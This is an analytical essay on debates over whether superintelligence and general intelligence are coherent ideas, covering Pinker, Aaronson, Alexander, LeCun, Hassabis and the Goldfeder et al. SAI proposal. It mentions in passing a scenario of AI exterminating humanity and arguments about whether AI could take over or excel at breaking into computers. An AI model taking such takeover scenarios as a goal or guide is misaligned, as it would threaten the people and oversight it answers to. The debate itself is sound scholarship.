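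Pinker also argued that people use language mainly to express and perceive intentions, while GPT-3 only extrapolates text and has no way to represent an intention. He thought this was why nobody used it to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them.

That remark was out of date within a year. In May 2023 Google announced a tool that drafts messages in Gmail. The next month, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. Both uses are now ordinary. The invented cases support Pinker's doubts about reliability, but his explanation has held up less well. Developers trained text extrapolators further on people's ratings of their answers, and the models became much better at doing what users meant. The developers did not have to work out how to represent intentions, which Pinker had thought would be necessary.

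### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, so he gave the example of an AI that simulates Albert Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, he said, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. He added equally fast versions of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, of Jane Austen and of Pinker, all able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He didn't expect anyone to build AI this way, but he argued that if the mind is a computation, as Pinker also believes, then something we would all call superintelligent is possible in principle, and whether anyone can build it is an engineering question.

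Pinker answered that brilliance in one field does not extend to everything. He said that Einstein was less brilliant in quantum physics and wrongly believed that only a world government could save humanity. A faster Einstein would give the same bad advice sooner. That may be true, but an AI that worked out relativity in a week would be extraordinary whatever its politics, and Aaronson's example also included minds with other talents.

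Pinker's more technical reply was that speeding up a search by a constant factor helps little when the number of possibilities grows exponentially, as the number of possible scientific theories must. If finding a theory takes a series of choices with two options each, every added choice doubles the number of candidates. A searcher who works 1,000 times faster can therefore handle only about ten more choices, because 2^10 is 1,024. The table shows how many choices a searcher can cover if fewer or more options remain at each one.

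| Average options open at each choice | Choices covered with a million checks | Choices covered with a billion checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 76 | 114 |

Pinker is right that speed adds little to how much a blind search can cover. But he went too far in calling a thousandfold speed-up "a rounding error" in the time it takes to find a correct theory. As another reader, John Lawrence Aspden, pointed out, the search would finish a thousand times sooner. A three-year search would take about a day.

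Good scientists dismiss most options without trying them, and the table shows that this makes speed more valuable. When an average of 1.2 options stay open at each choice, the same speed-up covers 38 more choices instead of 10.

Pinker had objected that progress depends on the quality of an intelligence and not just its speed. Aaronson made the decisive point in the comments that the simulation has both. Because it simulates Einstein, it already has his talent for finding shortcuts through the space of theories, and it also runs faster than he did.

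It is less clear how much the fast Einstein would go on to discover. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who also took part in the emails, imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity and atoms. The likely result would be thousands of mediocre papers. Davis granted that a fast Einstein might produce relativity within a week, but saw no reason to be confident about what would come next. The real Einstein spent decades on an alternative to quantum mechanics that led nowhere. Aaronson accepted that a thousand more years might have added little to Einstein's discoveries, but considered this a radical view rather than a reasonable default.

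Pinker's best reply was that science has to wait for experiments. Particle accelerators and clinical trials don't run faster when scientists think faster, so thinking a thousand times faster won't make science go a thousand times faster. If a ten-year project takes eight years of thinking and two years of experiments, the fast thinker still needs just over two years, which is about five times faster. The delay matters less when the data already exist. Mateus Araújo, also in the comments, argued that physicists had everything they needed for special relativity by 1862, 43 years before Einstein published it. The need for experiments limits how quickly an AI could pull ahead of human scientists, but it doesn't keep the AI at their level, because they have to wait for experiments too.

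### Whether g extends beyond people

Pinker defends g, the general factor behind people's scores on mental tests, as a valid measure that correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the brain's cortex. The writer Sarah Constantin also challenged him, asking why, if g measures something real, it should stop making sense just above the highest human scores. Pinker answered in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), published in July.

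Pinker replied that g describes differences among people within the narrow human range, and that it probably reflects the overall efficiency of the brain. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of a car and to the total score in a pentathlon. A car with a more powerful engine may well have a better sound system, and better swimmers may also be better fencers, but neither total explains how an engine or a body works. He saw no use in extrapolating such a total to a "superathlete". He added that if superintelligence meant sky-high IQ scores, we have had it since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

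Pinker wins this exchange, because a factor found among people doesn't show where anything else would rank. His example from the 1970s illustrates this well. Memory for digits correlates with other mental abilities in people, but programmers could build it without the others.

This only removes one reason to expect superintelligence, though. Pinker had said in June that g is like horsepower, a meaningful variable that doesn't explain how cars move. But a Ford Model T had 20 horsepower, many family cars now have 200, and electric cars reach the same figures with a completely different mechanism. So intelligence could be a set of mechanisms and still increase far beyond the human range. Extrapolating intelligence is difficult because nobody has a unit for it as clear as horsepower.

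### Recognizable or possible

Pinker also explained in July that by calling superintelligence incoherent, he meant that it is not "physically realizable". He said people can define it, as they can define a miracle or a perpetual motion machine, and would recognize it if they saw it. He compared it to the powers of Superman, whom anyone would recognize. We have machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, but each uses its own technology, and no single advanced physiology provides all of Superman's powers.

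Aaronson called this a big departure from what Pinker had seemed to say before. He had thought Pinker was saying that we could not recognize a superintelligence at all. Aaronson considers a concept coherent if we could recognize an example of it, so a perpetual motion machine is coherent, though presumably impossible, while a square circle is not coherent.

Aaronson has a good case. In June Pinker called the concept of general intelligence meaningless and asked for a criterion of intelligence before anyone worried about superintelligence. In July he said his objection had nothing to do with the word being meaningless. He could answer that "general intelligence" and "superintelligence" are different terms, but in June he used the same argument to dismiss both.

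Pinker's July position is clearer but needs more evidence. A perpetual motion machine would break the laws of thermodynamics, but Pinker named no law that a superintelligence would break. Aaronson doubted that the human brain is close to the physical limit, citing some of the same biological limits as Kaura, such as the width of the birth canal. The comparison with Superman supports Pinker's claim that no single ingredient produces every ability, but it doesn't rule out engineers combining many abilities in one machine.

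Aaronson ended by asking what will happen when devices do everything important much better than we can. He asked whether Pinker was predicting that this won't happen for thousands of years, or that it might happen this century but the devices would still be mere tools. This is a better question than whether the concept is coherent, because Pinker would have to make a prediction to answer it.

In June Aaronson had also argued that the outcome for humanity depends little on whether AI is general. If every AI had a narrow goal, such as proving one theorem or making one hit film, but did its job better than the best people, humanity would still live in what he called "a giant AI-run preschool or retirement home".

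### The letters of 2026

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined, saying that formal debates are a spectator sport, and gave his arguments in writing in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). Alexander (2026) quotes and answers them in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

One of Pinker's arguments is that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He says that people who forecast doom instead treat intelligence as "a quantity of power", which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans, smart humans and finally an omniscient AI.

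Pinker has kept both main ideas of the 2018 book, the mechanism and the limits on knowledge, but this version is more modest than the 2022 one. It leaves out the claims that general intelligence is meaningless and that every goal has its own intelligence. It is also compatible with superintelligence, since a machine could be bad at some problems and still be better than people at all of them. For example, an AI might predict earthquakes poorly but still better than any seismologist.

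Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will pass us. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling argument that it will do so just below human level.

Each GPT is better than the one before it at nearly everything, so the models are easy to rank against each other. They are harder to rank against people, because in August 2026 the best models were ahead on some abilities and behind on others, and there was no single point at which AI passed us. Without a single scale, Alexander's conclusion holds only if AI keeps improving at each important ability until it is ahead on all of them. But he is right that Pinker needs to explain why progress would stop below human level, and calling intelligence a mechanism doesn't explain that.

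Alexander also argues that abilities are correlated in animals and in AI. He overstates the animal evidence when he says that studies of rats, primates and birds confirm a general factor across species. The research supports only a loose tendency for abilities to be correlated. His source for birds, a 2014 study by Evan MacLean and colleagues, used only two tasks, which is too few to reveal a general factor, and both measured self-control.

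Pinker's argument is stronger for AI. He notes that the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. If the skills do improve without specific training, the models have a shared underlying ability, and developers have not just improved each skill separately. Epoch AI's benchmark scores could not settle that question.

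Alexander's strongest criticism is of Pinker's forecasts. In 2022 Pinker doubted that each larger model would avoid the mistakes of the one before, mainly because these systems had no model of the world. He thought huge amounts of training data could at best compensate for this lack. One of those mistakes was failing to say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then another. GPT-4 could answer correctly, and Alexander writes that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially, but the length of the tasks it can complete has since doubled many times.

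But Alexander goes too far in suggesting that Pinker found any further improvement implausible. Pinker wrote in 2018 that AI programs "will surely get better". In 2022 he predicted better gadgets and said that a model without the old mistakes would still not show that AGI was close. So his failed forecasts don't refute his view that intelligence is a set of mechanisms, though they show that this view didn't help him predict what the mechanisms could do.

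The Navier–Stokes result doesn't count against his claim about experiments either, because a mathematical proof doesn't require experiments. Medicine would be a better test, since a new drug still has to go through trials.

Pinker returned to the dispute in November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It opens with a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity in 2030, and with Alexander's estimates that the chance of human extinction from AI is between one in five and one in three. Four days later Pinker was the guest on an episode of Michael Shermer's podcast, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), which discusses what "superintelligence" means.

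Pinker's basic view of intelligence seems not to have changed. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) credits him for still calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir. Robbins notes that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it, so their real disagreement is about what kind of thing it is. When Alexander speaks of machines significantly smarter than humans, Robbins asks, "Smarter at what?" Pinker made the same point about goals in 2022. The question is fair, but Alexander can answer it by listing abilities, without treating intelligence as an elixir.

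## Yann LeCun's claim that human intelligence is specialized

LeCun dislikes the term AGI as much as Pinker does, but he makes a bolder forecast than Pinker or Kelly. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview in the journal *Daedalus*, he says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. In slides for an earlier talk, he wrote that they will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. He objects only to the word "general", which he thinks doesn't describe human intelligence either.

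LeCun has said for years that human intelligence is specialized. In 2019 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it is "nothing like general" (excerpted in AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*). At Columbia University in October 2024 he said that humans are highly specialized and that the only problems we can imagine are the ones we can imagine (Currin, 2024, *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). In a Paris talk in February 2025, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" and proposed "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI, instead. AMI is now the name of the company he founded after leaving Meta. In December 2025 he called general intelligence "complete BS" on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 2025). In July 2026 he posted that the G in AGI is nonsense.

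### The optic nerve and the counting argument

LeCun gave Fridman two arguments. The first is a thought experiment about the optic nerve, which carries signals from each eye through about a million fibres. Suppose a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles the fibres, always in the same way. No information is lost, but points that are neighbours in the world now reach distant parts of the visual cortex, where neurons connect mainly to other neurons nearby. LeCun says the child would never learn to see as well as other people. He concludes that our visual system is specialized for a world in which nearby points are related.

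LeCun is probably right that the visual cortex can't unscramble an image whose pixels have been shuffled, but people have other ways to do it. In 2007 Nicolas Le Roux, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues showed that a program could work out roughly where about a thousand shuffled pixels belonged after seeing about a thousand images. The program used the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. People invented that method, so human intelligence as a whole can unscramble images that the visual cortex can't.

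The second argument is based on counting tasks. Suppose a task is to look at some yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. With two inputs there are four possible patterns. A rule assigns yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2^4, or 16, possible rules. With 20 inputs there are 1,048,576 patterns and 2^1,048,576 possible rules.

A million bits can completely describe at most 2^1,000,000 different machines, each of which follows one rule. Together, these machines cover at most a fraction 2^−48,576 of the rules for 20 inputs, which is one divided by a number with 14,623 digits. LeCun used a million inputs, one for each fibre, and said there were 2^1,000,000 rules. That is the number of patterns. The number of rules is 2^(2^1,000,000), so his point is even stronger than he said.

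The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every finite machine. Two million bits are enough for every rule with 20 inputs, but not for every rule with 21. If the brain has 100 trillion connections and each takes 32 bits to describe, it can't cover every rule with 52 inputs. A superintelligence with a million times as much memory couldn't cover every rule with 72. By this standard, a mouse, a person and a superintelligence all cover practically none of the possible tasks, so it is no use for comparing them.

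Nearly all the missing rules also have no pattern. "Answer yes if more than half the inputs are yes" is a short rule that a learner could discover from examples. A typical rule for 20 inputs is more like a list of 1,048,576 coin flips, one for each combination of inputs. Someone who had seen a million of the answers would still have to guess the other 48,576.

LeCun accepts part of this. He compares what we can't grasp to heat, the motion of molecules that we ignore when we describe a gas by its temperature and pressure. He adds that those motions might have a strong structure that we are not wired to perceive. That would be a blind spot, but counting possible rules gives no evidence that it exists. The counting argument refutes universality, the idea that a finite mind could learn every possible task, but leaves open whether one mind could learn a very wide range of tasks in a world with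 a lot of structure.

### The dispute with Demis Hassabis

Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded to the podcast on X. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat in the kind of data it learns from, but argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

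LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He granted that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said people would be horribly inefficient at most of them. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, gave a longer answer in February 2026. They consider it far from obvious that brains are approximate Turing machines. Even if brains are, they argue, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite. They therefore conclude that people have neither general intelligence in Hassabis's sense nor universal intelligence.

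LeCun is right that the Turing-machine argument shows little. A home computer from 1980 could also run any program if it had unlimited memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. But his answer has the same weakness as the counting argument, because it measures people against all possible problems.

Hassabis made a better argument about chess. LeCun had said on the podcast that people "suck" at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Hassabis replied that it is amazing people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. His argument is about what people have learned with the limited time and memory they have.

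One of LeCun's examples supports Hassabis. At Columbia, LeCun pointed out that any 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, while no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. He was criticizing AI, but the example also shows that people can quickly learn a skill they didn't evolve to have. Driving does rely on old skills such as judging distance and speed, as LeCun could reply, but using old skills for new tasks is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

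*General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025), a blog post published two days after the podcast, defines generality as the capacity to become competent in new domains through learning and abstraction. It argues that LeCun can deny that people have general intelligence only by counting every possible problem in every possible universe. That is a fair criticism of the counting argument, but it doesn't refute LeCun's narrower point that people learn some things far more easily than others.

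LeCun and Hassabis agreed more about the technology. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, both doubted that large language models would lead to human-level intelligence. They disagreed more about the timing. Later that year Hassabis said AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder, while LeCun had dismissed predictions of AGI in a year or two as "complete delusion".

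### A replacement for AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to give up AGI as a goal. They say a definition of the goal should be feasible and that it should be consistent, so that anything that fits it really is general. They also say researchers should be able to measure progress towards it. They reject all the definitions they examine, including these four.

| Definition | Test it fails, according to the paper | Reason |
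|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: an AI that matches a well-educated adult | Consistency | Human cognition is not general. |
| François Chollet, an AI researcher: intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills | Consistency | Chollet admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. |
| Legg and Hutter: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Feasibility | No finite system can do well in all computable environments. |
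| OpenAI: systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | Measurement | Testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks. |

The consistency test is too strict, because it takes "general" to mean "universal". A store can be called "general" without selling everything. The feasibility objection to Legg and Hutter also fails, because a scale can be useful even if nobody can reach the top.

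The paper's main example of human specialization is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player in history. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, because it is fairly easy to write a program that plays much better. But generality is about how many things someone can do, and the example only shows how well Carlsen does one of them. A person who plays chess badly, cooks and drives has a more general intelligence than a chess program that beats Carlsen.

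The paper proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. The measure of SAI is how quickly a system learns new skills. According to the paper, progress is likely to come from self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data, and from world models, which predict the results of actions.

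Measuring the speed of learning is a good idea, because developers can train a model for any fixed list of tests, and a high score on the list doesn't show how the model would cope with something new. However, SAI doesn't easily meet the paper's own test of measurability. One AI might learn languages quickly and surgery slowly, and another the reverse, so ranking them by speed requires weighting the tasks, as any overall score does. Goldfeder and colleagues count only tasks with "utility", but don't define the word. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible definitions and say the choice is largely separate from their argument. But the choice affects the measurement, because the same AIs could rank differently under the two definitions.

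An AI that can learn to beat people at any human task is also what many people mean by AGI. People who worry about AI risk had already made this point about LeCun's slides, arguing that if machines will surpass us in every domain where we are intelligent, his complaint about AGI is only about the word. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they name a field's goal, because the belief that people are general encourages developers to copy people. That is a reasonable point about research, but an SAI that had learned every human task would still dominate us.

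### What the No Free Lunch theorem shows

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will beat generalists, and they rely partly on the No Free Lunch theorem. In a small example of the theorem, two yes-or-no inputs make four patterns, and there are 16 possible rules for assigning a yes or no answer to each pattern. Suppose a learner sees the correct answers for three patterns and has to guess the fourth. Two of the rules will always fit those three answers, and one gives yes for the fourth pattern while the other gives no. Every method of guessing is therefore right half the time, averaged over all 16 rules.

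This average treats all 16 rules as equally likely, but in our world they aren't, because objects keep their shape, causes have regular effects and words follow grammar. A learner that expects such regularities can do much better than chance on a huge range of problems. The theorem also applies to specialists. Averaged over all possible problems, a program that predicts protein shapes does no better than any other.

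Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a similar reply in 2017, when Chollet used the theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky said the theorem is irrelevant in a world as orderly as ours and that human intelligence applies much more widely than a chimpanzee's. Others have pointed out that people are better than apes at most of the mental tasks discussed in this debate, so the theorem doesn't prevent one mind from being better than another at many things at once.

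The paper's other arguments are more practical. One is that if a system with finite energy divides it among infinitely many tasks, it has almost none for each. But nobody needs an AI that can do infinitely many tasks, and related tasks can share much of what a system learns. Suppose two tasks share skills that take 60 hours to learn. A generalist with 100 hours of training can use 60 on the shared skills and 20 on each task, so it gets 80 hours of useful training for each. Two specialists would need 80 hours each, or 160 in total, to match it. A specialist with 100 hours for one task would still be ahead on that task, so the best choice depends on how much the tasks share and how much each hour of training costs.

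Sharing can also do harm, which researchers call negative transfer. A neural network learns by adjusting numbers called parameters, and if two tasks require opposite changes to the same parameters, training on one can make the network worse at the other. Many large models reduce this problem by processing each input with only a subset of their parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as specialization, and they accept that a single AI might match a protein specialist if it specialized internally. This is a large exception, because if one system can contain many specialists, the benefits of specialization are no obstacle to building a machine that can do almost everything.

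### Specialists and generalists in practice

The paper's best evidence for specialized AI is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins. Its designers chose its architecture and training for that one task, and it became far more accurate than earlier methods. The paper concludes that we should use different AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry. LeCun also discusses AlphaFold with Manyika, saying that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", although he hopes for more generic ones in future.

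In mathematics, by contrast, general-purpose models have overtaken specialized systems. In 2024 DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two specialized systems, one for geometry and one for formal proofs. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of DeepMind's general-purpose Gemini model reached the gold-medal standard working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. OpenAI also reached gold with a general-purpose model. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the later models benefited from another year of progress.

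A generalist is most useful for rare tasks that combine several skills. Deciphering a coded letter from the Napoleonic Wars, for example, can require knowing old French, military history and codes, and few companies would pay to build a specialist for it. AlphaFold, by contrast, had a single well-defined task and a large public collection of known protein structures to learn from.

The best evidence for LeCun's doubts about general-purpose models is that they are much weaker in the physical world. In Paris in July 2026, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He has also said that robots still can't do what any cat can. These gaps show that being good with text doesn't automatically make a model good with objects.

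But LeCun's own solution depends on broad learning. His former group at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. According to the group's summary, quoted by Language Log, the model could then plan how robot arms in two laboratories should pick up and place objects, without any training data from those robots. A specialist model trained only on the 62 hours would have had far less to learn from. So the robotics gap is a reason to train AI on more kinds of data, which would make it more general.

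### Progress one field at a time

LeCun also uses the unevenness of AI to argue that it won't take over. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, the reporter 박 (2026) presents this as a reply to calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. LeCun added that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it only reproduces knowledge people already have.

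Gradual progress would help people notice dangerous abilities and respond before the next system arrived, but it can still be fast. If the length of the tasks an AI can complete doubles every four months, as METR's recent measurements suggest, it grows eightfold in a year without any sudden jump. And if abilities improve separately, an AI could become very good at breaking into computers long before it could fold laundry. LeCun's two exceptions, mathematics and software, are also among the abilities that AI research needs most, so progress there could speed up progress elsewhere.

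The argument fits badly with SAI as well. An AI that people have to train separately for each field may well advance one field at a time. But LeCun and his co-authors want an AI that learns new tasks as quickly as possible, including every task that people now do better than AI. The closer they come to that goal, the less time will pass between an AI's success in one field and its success in the next.
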